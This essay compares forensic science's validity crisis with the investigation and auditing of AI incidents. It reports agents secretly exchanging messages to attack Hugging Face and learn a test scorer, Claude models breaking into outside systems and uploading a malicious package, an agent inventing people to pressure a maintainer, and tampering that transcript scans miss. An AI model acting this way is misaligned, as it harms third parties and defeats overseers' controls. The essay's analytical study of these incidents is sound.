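# What Forensic Science's Validity Crisis Teaches AI Incident Investigation and Auditing

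## What went wrong in forensic science and what AI incident experts do

Forensic science uses scientific and technical methods to answer questions in legal cases, such as whose blood is on a shirt or which gun fired a bullet. For most of the twentieth century, American courts let forensic examiners testify, often claiming certainty, based on methods that nobody had properly tested. DNA analysis, which reached the courts in the late 1980s, gave lawyers a way to check some of that testimony, and much of what they checked turned out to be wrong or overstated. Researchers now do similar work when an AI system causes harm or nearly does. They try to establish what the system did and why, and companies, regulators and courts have to decide how far to believe them.

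### Matching a trace to its source

Most of the problems were in feature comparison techniques. An examiner takes a trace from a crime scene and a sample from a known source, looks for features the two share, and gives an opinion on whether that source left the trace. Examiners compare fingerprints, bullets, hair and bite marks this way. This description is close to the definition that the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) used in its 2016 review of the field.

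*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a 2009 National Academy of Sciences study ordered by Congress, describes a four-step procedure for fingerprints. First, the examiner analyses the latent print, the often smudged and partial impression from the scene, and decides whether it has enough detail to use. Second, the examiner compares it with the suspect's print. Third, the examiner names the suspect's finger as the source if the prints agree enough, excludes it if they differ enough, and otherwise calls the result "inconclusive". Fourth, a second examiner repeats the work, sometimes already knowing what the first one concluded. No rule fixes how many details must agree. American examiners have deliberately kept that threshold subjective so they can weigh the quality of the detail as well as the amount.

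Firearms examiners work in a similar way. A gun barrel scratches the softer metal of each bullet fired through it, and an examiner compares the scratches on two bullets side by side under a microscope. The examiners' professional association lets its members attribute a bullet to a particular gun when the agreement exceeds the best agreement known between marks from different tools. The association doesn't quantify that "best agreement", so each examiner has to judge it from experience. Hair examiners compare colour, thickness, the distribution of pigment and about a dozen other traits. Bite-mark examiners compare a cast of someone's teeth with an injury in skin, which stretches, swells and heals.

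Seeing that two things look alike is easier than knowing how often things from different sources look just as alike. The committee found that no accepted statistics on this existed for hair. A DNA analyst, by contrast, can calculate the probability of a chance match, because every case compares the same segments (thirteen in the standard American test of the time) and population studies provide the necessary statistics.

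### Why courts accepted it

Courts accepted examiners' experience in place of such figures. Fingerprint examiners told them that a long apprenticeship, typically two years at the FBI Laboratory, gives a newcomer a sense of which features are rare. Courts had admitted fingerprint evidence since at least 1911, and each court could cite earlier decisions.

In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal trial judges, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, to make sure that scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant. It suggested that they consider whether anyone had tested the technique and what its error rate was, but little changed for feature comparison. In *United States v. Crisp* (2003) a federal appeals court upheld fingerprint evidence partly because an expert in an earlier case had put the error rate at "essentially zero". The judges agreed that more research would be welcome,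 but they would not suspend the use of a "bedrock forensic identifier" while they waited for it.

Judges also trusted cross-examination to expose bad science, although few defence lawyers had the money or the expert witnesses to attempt it. Some judges saw the problem but felt unable to act. In *United States v. Green*, Judge Gertner let a firearms examiner describe the similarities between shell casings but not declare a definite match. She allowed even that "reluctantly", because every court since *Daubert* had let such testimony in and she expected the appeals courts to reverse any other ruling.

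There was some reason to defer to experience, since trained examiners notice things that jurors would miss. But experience improves judgement only when people find out about their mistakes, and hair and bite-mark examiners seldom did in ordinary casework. A conviction seemed to confirm the examiner's conclusion, even when the examiner's own testimony had helped to convict the defendant.

### DNA as an outside check

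DNA analysis broke that circle because its basic science was developed outside law enforcement, with funding from the National Institutes of Health and other research bodies. Courts also examined the method closely from the start. Once laboratories could use it to test old evidence, they could give an answer that did not depend on the original examiner.

Between 1989 and the 2009 study, DNA tests exonerated 220 convicted people in the United States, according to the Innocence Project, an organisation that takes up such cases. Kirk Odom was exonerated in 2012. He had gone to prison for a 1981 rape after the victim picked him out and an FBI specialist testified that a hair on her nightgown was consistent with his. About thirty years later, DNA tests showed that neither the hair nor the semen from the scene was his.

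The legal scholars Michael Saks and Jonathan Koehler reported that errors in forensic testing had contributed to 63 percent of 86 convictions that ended in exoneration, though other writers have contested the percentage. Even if correct, it would not be an error rate for the field, because exonerations include only cases in which something had already gone wrong. The exonerations did establish that experienced examiners could be confident and mistaken, and that a trial would not necessarily catch their mistakes. The concerns also extended beyond hair analysis. In 2004 the FBI had to withdraw its identification of an Oregon lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, from a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings.

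The National Academy of Sciences committee then went through the disciplines one at a time. Its central finding was that, nuclear DNA analysis aside, nobody had rigorously shown that any forensic method could consistently, and with a high degree of certainty, tie a piece of evidence to one particular person or object. Below that headline its verdicts varied a good deal:

- **Fingerprints.** The committee thought it plausible that a careful comparison can tell whether two prints share a source. It rejected claims of a zero error rate. It also took apart a favourite argument of the profession, that fingerprints are unique. Even if every finger differs from every other, it does not follow that an examiner can tell two smudged, partial impressions apart.
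- **Firearms.** Features common to a make or model help to narrow down the possible guns. For going further, to one gun, the field had no precisely defined procedure.
- **Hair.** The committee found no scientific support for linking a hair to one person without nuclear DNA.
- **Bite marks.** Nobody gave the committee evidence of a scientific basis for identifying one biter to the exclusion of everyone else, though it thought the method could sometimes rule a suspect out.

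Other work came out well. The identification of illegal drugs, for instance, uses standard analytical chemistry, and the committee judged its foundations sound.

In most of the weak disciplines, the committee had found a lack of studies, not evidence that the methods fail. Some untested methods may be quite good, but neither the examiners who use them nor the judges who have to rule on them have any way to tell which.

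### Counting an examiner's errors

Researchers can test forensic methods the way they routinely test medical diagnostics, by measuring how often they give the wrong answer. The testers assemble cases for which they know the *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer, and hide it from the examiners. They then count how many of the examiners' answers are wrong. The committee illustrated this with an imaginary study in which an analyst looks at hair samples from 200 people and decides whether each person belongs to a group called "class C".

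| | Analyst answers "class C" | Analyst answers "not class C" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly class C | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Truly not class C | 2 | 98 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the feature in which the examiner reports it, here 95 out of 100, or 95 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of cases without the feature in which the examiner reports it anyway, here 2 out of 100, or 2 percent. An examiner needs to do well on both, because answering "class C" every time would give a sensitivity of 100 percent but also a false positive rate of 100 percent.

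A court usually wants to know how often this analyst is right when reporting "class C". In the table, 95 of 97 such reports are right, or about 98 percent, but this figure depends on the mix of cases. If the same analyst, with the same skill, examined 100 samples from class C and 10,000 from outside it, the analyst would correctly report 95 of the first group as class C and wrongly report 200 of the second. Only 95 of those 295 reports, roughly a third, would be right. A claim that a method is "98 percent accurate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which share it refers to and what cases it came from.

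No table like this one existed for real hair comparison. The nearest thing was an FBI study of 80 hairs that examiners had "associated" with a known person under the microscope. Tests of mitochondrial DNA, which laboratories can recover from a hair without its root, contradicted 9 of the 80 associations, or about 11 percent (the committee's text gives 12.5). This is the share of positive answers that were wrong, not the false positive rate, which also depends on how many hairs from other people the examiners correctly rejected. It is probably an underestimate, because relatives on the mother's side share the same mitochondrial DNA, and the test can therefore refute an association but not prove one.

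### The FBI hair review

The 2009 findings, together with three exonerations in cases where FBI hair examiners had testified, led to the largest review of old forensic testimony that the United States had attempted. The FBI and the Department of Justice agreed with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) that an examiner could tell a jury that a hair might have come from the defendant, but could not imply that it came from nobody else or give odds without data. Reviewers then read transcripts of trials from before mitochondrial DNA testing became routine.

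Norman Reimer, NACDL's executive director, reported the first results of the FBI's review of hair comparison testimony in NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*. By March 2015 the FBI had reviewed about 500 of the nearly 3,000 cases the government had identified. In 268 of them, an examiner's trial testimony had pointed to the defendant's guilt, and in 257 of those (96 percent) the testimony contained erroneous statements. At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of their cases. Almost every examiner had made errors in testimony or reports (26 of 27 by Reimer's count, 26 of 28 in most other accounts). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *FBI admits to flawed forensic testimony* reported that 14 of the defendants sentenced to death had by then been executed or had died in prison. It also noted that there may have been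 other evidence of guilt in cases with flawed testimony.

The 96 percent figure measures how often examiners claimed more than their method could support. In a trial where the examiner overstated the match, a hair may still have come from the defendant. Overstated testimony and mistaken matches need different remedies. Better microscopes or better training in examining hair would not have prevented the errors in the 257 trials, because the fault was in what the examiners claimed.

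### AI incidents and those who explain them

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused or nearly caused harm, and which someone must explain afterwards. An investigator works backwards from the event, while an auditor examines a system before anything has gone wrong and reports whether it has a dangerous flaw. Both are examiners in the forensic sense, since they apply a method to evidence and state a conclusion that others will act on.

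The recent incidents mostly involve *AI agents*. An agent is an AI model that can use tools to run commands, write files or use the internet, and that works towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Current models usually write out some reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act. The *transcript* records the whole run, including the instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Transcripts are the investigator's main evidence, and they can be enormous. Investigators search them, often with the help of other AI models, and read the important ones closely. Some also question the model, or restart it partway through a run with one detail changed to see whether it acts differently.

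Three cases from 2026 come up repeatedly in this report. All began in cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers instruct a model to break into a practice target, often to retrieve a piece of secret data called a "flag" as proof of success.

In July 2026, agents running OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a research group, found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but many of them, usually ones whose task was impossible by mistake, discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there,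 and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. The investigators judged that its main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had about 1,300 transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, described four incidents, involving four models and seven runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research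 model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found the first three incidents but missed the fourth, which came to light in August.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, although in this case the internet access was deliberate. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer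 into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI could not yet tell to what extent the agent took the situation to be a fictional test.

A second person can check much of this against the record, such as whether a model uploaded a package. Conclusions about why a model acted are harder to check, and one of them has already changed. In July Anthropic reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a fuller analysis, the company decided that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but a regulator reading the July account had no independent way to find its weakness, and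 no equivalent of a DNA test exists to settle what a model took to be real. Jurors listening to a hair examiner in the 1980s were in much the same position. They could judge how experienced and confident the examiner was, but they needed to know whether the method worked and had no way to tell.

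## Stating exactly what the expert claims

In December 2025 a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed in one region for 13 hours. According to unnamed sources in a Financial Times report, summarised by GeekWire, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon answered that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI".

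Both accounts could be true, and the two sides may disagree about little except the word "cause". Amazon said that a badly configured role had caused the problem and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool, but it did not deny that Kiro gave the command. The newspaper's sources described what the agent chose to do with the access it had.

"The AI did it" can mean that a particular system acted, that it acted for a particular reason, or that its act caused the injury. People also claim tampering, for instance that someone altered a model's instructions, logs or *weights* (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). An auditor may also report finding nothing wrong. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and an expert can be right about one and wrong about another.

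### The hierarchy of propositions

Forensic scientists had the same problem, and in the 1990s Roger Cook, Ian Evett and their colleagues at the Forensic Science Service of England and Wales worked out a way of dealing with it. They sorted the questions a court might ask into levels. Hicks, Buckleton and colleagues (2022), in *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, give examples of each:

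- **Source.** The bloodstain came from the defendant, or it came from someone unknown.
- **Activity.** Mr Smith was driving the car when it crashed and Mr Jones was the passenger, or the other way round.
- **Offence.** Mr Smith committed the burglary, or he had nothing to do with it.

More sensitive DNA tests later made a "sub-source" level necessary, because laboratories could get a profile from a trace too small to identify as blood, saliva or anything else.

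At every level, the scientist compares two rival propositions by estimating how probable the findings would be if each were true. Dividing one probability by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*. A ratio of 1 means the findings don't help choose between the propositions.

A scientist needs to know more to make a claim at a higher level. To say whose blood it is, the scientist mainly needs to know how rare the DNA profile is. To say what someone did, the scientist also needs to know how easily DNA moves between people and objects, how long it stays on them, and how much of it would be there even if the person hadn't done it. Whether the act was an offence often depends on intent or consent, which a DNA profile doesn't help establish.

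The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence* works through an invented robbery in which an intruder ties a woman's wrists with her own tights. Suppose DNA on the tights matches a suspect. At the sub-source level, which concerns only whose DNA it is, the likelihood ratio might be as high as a billion. But the suspect says he brushed against a woman's legs in a crowded pub that evening, and the victim remembers someone doing so. If that may have been him, the question becomes how his DNA got onto the tights, and the match alone can't answer it. The scientist would have to look at how much of his DNA is on the tights and whether it is where the intruder pulled them tight.

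### Sliding up a level

A jury seems to have missed this distinction in 2001, when it convicted Barry George of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando. Part of the case against him was a single particle of firearms residue that investigators found in his coat pocket almost a year after the shooting. The jury heard that the particle was "consistent with" having come from the cartridge that killed her. That is a weak statement about the particle's source, but jurors could easily take it as evidence that George fired the gun.

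Evett later went over the finding with the prosecution's firearms expert, who put the chance of finding one such particle at about 1 in 100 whether or not George was the killer. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2007. At the retrial the judge excluded the particle evidence, and the jury acquitted George.

The lower claim can even be correct. In California, prosecutors charged Lukis Anderson with murder after a laboratory found his DNA on the victim's fingernails. The DNA was his, but Scientific American reported that he had spent the night of the murder in hospital, and that the paramedics who treated him had carried his DNA to the scene a few hours later. He spent several months in jail, according to the county crime laboratory's account of the case, *The Importance of a Combined DNA Index System (CODIS) DNA Hit Follow-Up* (Mehmet, 2017).

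*Evaluation of Forensic DNA Traces When Propositions of Interest Relate to Activities* rejects the idea that experts should stay at the source level, where they are on firm ground, because this is a "safe course" only for the scientist. The court still has to decide what happened, but without the expert's help. European guidelines quoted in *The Importance of Critically Examining the Level of Propositions* accept source-level findings only where there is no risk that the court will misread them. A large, fresh bloodstain at a burglar's point of entry would qualify if the suspect says he has never been in the building.

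### Where the AI claims fit

*Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) reduces the investigation of an AI incident to two questions: "Did the AI system cause the incident?" and "Why?" The first question covers both whether the system made the decisions and whether those decisions led to the harm. One approach the paper suggests is to estimate how likely the suspect system was to make the observed decisions, compared with other models. This is a likelihood ratio about the source of the decisions, so it would not show that they led to the harm.

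The table sorts the claims more finely.

| Claim | Nearest level | A rival to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| This model issued the command | Source | Another model, or a person using the same account, issued it |
| Someone tampered with the weights, instructions or logs | Activity | A routine update or a fault changed them |
| The model acted for this reason | Activity, shading into intent | Something else in its training or instructions led to the same act |
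| The act caused the injury | Activity | The injury would have happened anyway |
| The company is legally to blame | Offence | The company took reasonable care |
| The audit found nothing wrong | Whichever level the search addressed | The flaw is there and the auditors missed it |

These levels don't always fit AI incidents neatly. Hicks and colleagues advise practitioners to state an issue clearly rather than force it into a level. The hardest issue to place is why a model acted as it did. Forensic scientists leave a defendant's intent to jurors, who have spent their lives working out why other people do things. Jurors have no such experience with AI models, so courts will want AI experts to explain a model's reasons, which is the kind of finding DNA scientists have learned not to give.

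Asking why an agent did something can also mean more than one thing. METR's list of questions for investigators, as The Decoder reported it, separates how an agent's reasoning developed during an incident from whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A transcript is good evidence of how the reasoning developed, though the reasoning a model writes down may not be what drove its behaviour. The transcript contains little or nothing about the training.

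Claims about AI move to a higher level as easily as forensic claims do. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa. When a user asked why, the reply was that its creators at xAI had instructed it to, according to an AFP story carried by SpaceDaily. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quoted its statement that someone had bypassed the review process for changes to Grok's instructions. Grok's reply was some evidence that its instructions mentioned the topic, but not of who had written them or whether the company had approved them. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, which would let outsiders check the wording but not who had authorised it.

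Anthropic's July account of its own incidents similarly jumped from what Claude had written about being in a simulation to what Claude believed.

### When the expert finds nothing

Hicks and colleagues point out that absence of evidence is sometimes evidence of absence, depending on how likely the search was to find nothing if the thing was there. If the laboratory had found no residue in Barry George's pocket, the result would not have been evidence either way, because after a year an expert would expect to find none whether he was guilty or innocent.

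An experiment by Schneider and Breitinger shows the same thing for tampering. They imagined a drone that drops a parcel when its camera sees a landing pad, and an attacker who retrains it to drop the parcel on a person. To imitate this, they trained 90 image-recognition networks. Thirty were clean, 30 had the normal training pictures for one action replaced with the attacker's, and 30 had the attacker's pictures added to the normal ones. They then measured each group's error rate on ordinary pictures.

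| | Error over all actions | Error on the targeted action |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Pictures replaced | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Pictures added | 0.44 | 0.42 |

An examiner who checked only the overall error would have passed all three groups. Checking the targeted action exposes the replaced pictures, so a normal score there is good evidence against that kind of tampering. The same score is almost no evidence against added pictures, because 0.42 is well within the normal variation between clean networks. Testing with pictures that resemble the attacker's own would reveal the tampering, but the examiner has to think of trying them. For many of the tampered networks, an examiner could truthfully report, "We tested the system's accuracy and found no sign of tampering."

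AISI faces this problem on a larger scale. After its July incident it began to look for similar behaviour in old evaluations, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts. How reassuring a clean result would be depends on how often the scan catches misconduct when it is present. Anthropic's scan of its own transcripts missed one of the four incidents now known. Four cases are too few to give a miss rate, but they show that it isn't zero. An auditor who finds nothing should therefore report what they searched for, where they looked, and how often their method finds misconduct when it is present.

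### What the investigator could get at

Even the most skilled expert cannot support some claims, because someone else holds the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With *white-box* access, the investigator has the model's weights and training data. With *grey-box* access, the investigator has records of the system in use, such as its logs, instructions and tool calls, but not the model. With *input-output* access, which the paper calls black-box, the investigator sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

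Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a financial advice firm that uses another company's AI agent, which can search a document store and carry out transactions. Over several weeks, the agent begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have poisoned the data used to adapt the model, corrupted an entry in the document store, or hidden instructions in something the agent read. A model update or weak controls on transactions might also explain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also raise the possibility that nobody attacked the system and it did harm while working as built, which investigators looking for an attacker could easily forget.

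Three parties investigate:

- **The company that supplies the model** has white-box access. It preserves the weights and the training data, then uses a technique that estimates which training examples most influenced the behaviour. This points to poisoned examples, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the finding as high confidence.
- **The advice firm** has grey-box access. It freezes a copy of the document store and lines up the logs. The suspect entry does not reproduce the steering by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured. The grade is medium.
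- **The regulator** has input-output access. It holds transcripts and a version number, and then learns that the supplier has already updated the model. Using a stand-in model, it can show a pattern of harmful advice but cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what the model was given to read. The grade is low.

The example shows well how an investigator's access limits what they can conclude. The confidence grades are less convincing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that techniques for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce, yet a finding from one of these techniques gets the top grade. An investigator who has all the evidence can still use an inaccurate method, as hair examiners did.

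Grading each claim separately would make more sense. A regulator with authentic transcripts can be very sure that the agent recommended the fraudulent product, while a supplier with every file can still be wrong about why it did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their scheme as an initial framework that nobody has yet evaluated on a set of real investigations.

Real access is also limited in time and scope. In the Hugging Face case, according to Redwood Research's summary, OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July, so the count of roughly 1,200 agents covers only that week. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and to staff who may share confidential information. With that access, METR could say something about whether similar behaviour happened at other times.

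### Can a one-off event have an error rate?

The comparison with fingerprints has a weakness, because a fingerprint examiner does the same task thousands of times. Reconstructing an AI incident is more like investigating a fire or an air crash, where each case has its own combination of causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, takes aviation as its model because crash investigators nearly always look beyond the technical failure to factors such as maintenance schedules and training.

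A serious objection to requiring error rates is that measuring one takes many similar cases with known answers. The attack on Hugging Face happened once, and nobody has a known answer to check an explanation against. An investigator who gave an explanation a 5 percent chance of error would have to choose a class of "similar" incidents, and a different choice would give a different figure. If courts insisted on a number, they would have to exclude every reconstruction or accept an invented statistic.

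The objection holds for the explanation as a whole, but not for the methods that produced it. The robbery with the tights also happened only once, but how much DNA a light touch leaves and how long it lasts are questions that arise in case after case, and laboratories can measure the answers. According to the Royal Statistical Society's guide, such data are often lacking, and scientists then rely on somewhat speculative estimates. More research would help. Fire investigators, for instance, had to give up several supposed signs of arson after test burns discredited them.

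AI investigators also reuse methods, such as searching transcripts, checking for tampering and tracing behaviour to training data. Researchers can test each method on cases they have built themselves, as Schneider and Breitinger did with their 90 networks. Others do this in auditing games, where auditors look for a planted flaw. It is therefore fair to ask an expert for the error rate of each method used, even when the incident is unique.

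Good results for each step of a reconstruction would still not show that the whole reconstruction is reliable. If it depends on five steps, each right 95 percent of the time and independent of the others, all five will be right only about 77 percent of the time. The steps may not be independent, for example if the same analysis agent read the transcripts for all of them. Investigators can also carry out every step correctly without having thought of the true explanation. Comparing many incidents may eventually show which explanations investigators tend to overlook, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still nascent.

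## Asking whether the method has been shown to work

An expert can give a jury an error rate only if somebody has measured one. Before 2009 hardly anyone had measured error rates for feature comparison, and examiners supplied their own estimates. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to one error in every 11 million cases, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. This calculation assumes that the FBI had learned of every mistake it made.

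*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by PCAST, the presidential science council, explains how to measure a method's error rate properly. It then reviews seven forensic methods to see whether anyone had measured their error rates that way.

### Two kinds of validity

PCAST split the question in two, following the federal rule on expert testimony. One clause requires "reliable principles and methods", and another requires that the expert has "reliably applied" them.

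*Foundational validity* requires tests showing that a method is repeatable (an examiner who sees the same samples again gets the same result), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate. The tests must measure accuracy both on samples that share a source, which gives the sensitivity, and on samples that don't, which gives the false positive rate. The method doesn't have to be perfect, but PCAST thought its false positive rate should certainly be below 5 percent, and well below that for some uses.

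*Validity as applied* concerns the examiner and the case. The examiner must have shown in proficiency tests that they can use the method, must have followed it this time and kept notes that others can check, and must not claim more accuracy than the studies found. PCAST wanted laboratories to mix test samples into ordinary casework without telling examiners, because people work differently when they know they are being tested. It accepted that most laboratories weren't ready for this. The proficiency tests that laboratories did use may have been too easy, since the president of the leading American supplier had said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community."

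The evidence in the case also has to resemble the evidence in the studies. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre founded by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported examiners' results on 373 test prints it had sorted by quality. Examiners reached correct conclusions on 67.7 percent of the "good" prints and 31.0 percent of the "ugly" ones. Wrong conclusions rose from 4.5 percent to 16.7 percent, so the error rate for good prints doesn't apply to ugly ones.

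### Why a subjective method needs a black-box study

PCAST called a method objective if its instructions are so precise that a machine, or a person using almost no judgement, could follow them. A chemical test for alcohol is objective, unlike a police officer's impression that a driver seemed drunk. Researchers can check an objective method one step at a time. Fingerprint and firearms examiners rely on their own judgement, so the important steps happen in their heads, where nobody can measure them.

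Asking the examiners to describe those steps doesn't help much. The firearms examiners' association defines "sufficient agreement" between two marks as agreement so close that another source is a "practical impossibility". PCAST criticized this definition as circular. The FBI Laboratory's reply was also circular, because it explained "practical impossibility" as the certainty an examiner has once the marks agree sufficiently.

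The remaining option is a *black-box study*, in which researchers give many examiners many problems with known answers and count the mistakes. PCAST insisted that no other evidence was enough. Codes of ethics, certificates and professional societies are no substitute, since pseudosciences have them too, and years of practice are no substitute either. When 15 Australian forensic dentists looked at pictures of six injuries, those with more than 20 years of experience tended to disagree most about whether human teeth had made the marks.

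PCAST accepted that experience is enough for some other judgments, such as when a surgeon judges whether another surgeon acted properly. But how often two different guns leave similar marks is a question of fact that someone has to investigate.

### Designing a test that examiners can fail

Firearms examiners did have studies to cite, and in four of them examiners made only 2 false matches in 10,230 answers. But all four used a *closed set*, meaning that every questioned bullet or cartridge case came from one of the guns whose test-fired samples were in the same package. An examiner could get full marks by pairing each item with whichever sample looked closest. In casework, the examiner may have no sample from the gun that fired the bullet.

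Another study left out the right gun for two of its 15 questioned samples. Examiners gave 330 answers on those two samples, including 4 false matches and 138 inconclusive answers. Excluding the inconclusive answers, the false positive rate was about 2 percent, roughly a hundred times the closed-set rate.

PCAST's other conditions also guard against flattering results. Neither the examiners nor anyone they deal with may know the answers. The study must include enough cases, and they must be as difficult as real ones. The researchers must also decide on their analysis beforehand, and *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff) shows why. Fingerprint examiners in the study made 42 false identifications in 995 definite answers about prints from different fingers, a rate of 4.2 percent. Of the 42, 35 seemed to be clerical errors, which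 can also send someone to prison. Without those the rate falls to 0.7 percent, but PCAST wouldn't accept a correction that the researchers had thought of after seeing the results.

The people who run the study should have no stake in the result, they should publish their data, and a separate group should get similar results. The most famous fingerprint study fails the first condition, because FBI scientists helped conduct it.

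### The verdicts

| Method | PCAST's finding in 2016 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture of two | Valid | Objective method, well tested |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Valid within a narrow range | With some software, three people, if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA |
| Fingerprints | Valid, with more errors than jurors would expect | Two black-box studies |
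| Firearms | Falls short | One black-box study, where PCAST required at least two |
| Shoeprints, linked to one particular shoe | Not valid | No studies of accuracy |
| Hair under the microscope | Not valid | No meaningful evidence of accuracy |
| Bite marks | Far from valid | False positive rates of about 1 in 6 in several tests |

Even the best method on this list has a human error rate. Two people's DNA profiles will almost never match by chance, but laboratories can swap or contaminate samples, and PCAST thought such failures might be hundreds of times more common than chance matches. An expert who gives only the probability of a chance match leaves out the larger risk of laboratory error.

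PCAST wanted NIST to take over this kind of evaluation. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) noted that NIST had a plan for doing so if it received funding. NIST has since published foundation reviews of several methods, including bite mark analysis and DNA mixture interpretation.

### The fingerprint study

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 520 pairs from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs hard to judge, they searched a database of more than 58 million people for prints that resembled the latent ones. An innocent suspect whom the police find through a database search is likely to have a print that resembles the latent one in the same way.

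Five examiners made six false identifications between them. No two made the same one, which suggests that a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would have caught them. Wrong exclusions were far more common. Examiners made them on 7.5 percent of same-finger pairs, and 85 percent of examiners made at least one. Yet 65 percent said they knew of none they had made since training.

About seven months later, 75 of the examiners looked at some of the pairs again. They gave definite answers on 476 pairs of prints from different fingers, including four that the same examiners had previously got wrong, and made no false identifications. That is encouraging, but it also shows that an examiner can give different answers on the same evidence.

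### The firearms study

The Defense Department's forensic science centre disliked the closed-set studies, and its director compared them to Sudoku, where each answer helps with the next. The centre and another defence agency paid the Ames Laboratory, an Energy Department research centre, for a better test. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) used 25 new pistols of a single model. Each examiner received 15 sets, each with one questioned cartridge case and three known to come from a single gun. The questioned case came from that same gun in five sets and from a different one in the other ten. The examiners didn't know these proportions, and no gun appeared in more than one of an examiner's sets.

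The 218 examiners who sent back results gave these answers:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Each had ten different-gun sets, so as a group they were wrong on 40 percent of them. The other 213 examiners made two false identifications in about 2,130 comparisons, or roughly one in a thousand. The average of 1 percent therefore describes almost none of the examiners. A court that hears this average still needs to know which kind of examiner is testifying, and only that examiner's own proficiency tests can help it find out.

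The laboratory later published the work as *A study of examiner accuracy in cartridge case comparisons. Part 1*. It also ran a larger study with the FBI, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021), in which 173 volunteers compared both bullets and cartridge cases from three types of firearm. Of the 20,130 comparisons, 8,640 measured accuracy. The rest measured whether examiners repeated their own conclusions and agreed with each other's, which the first study had not attempted. The larger study partly provides the second study that PCAST wanted, but it is less independent than PCAST had in mind, because three of the four researchers who wrote the first study also worked on this one, alongside FBI staff.

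### How high could the error rate be?

A method's true error rate can be above zero even if a study finds no errors. Suppose a method has a true error rate of *p*, and examiners use it on *n* independent cases. The chance that they get every case right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a perfect score is very unlikely.

The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have given such a good result less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives is the *upper 95 percent confidence bound*. To find it, set

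(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

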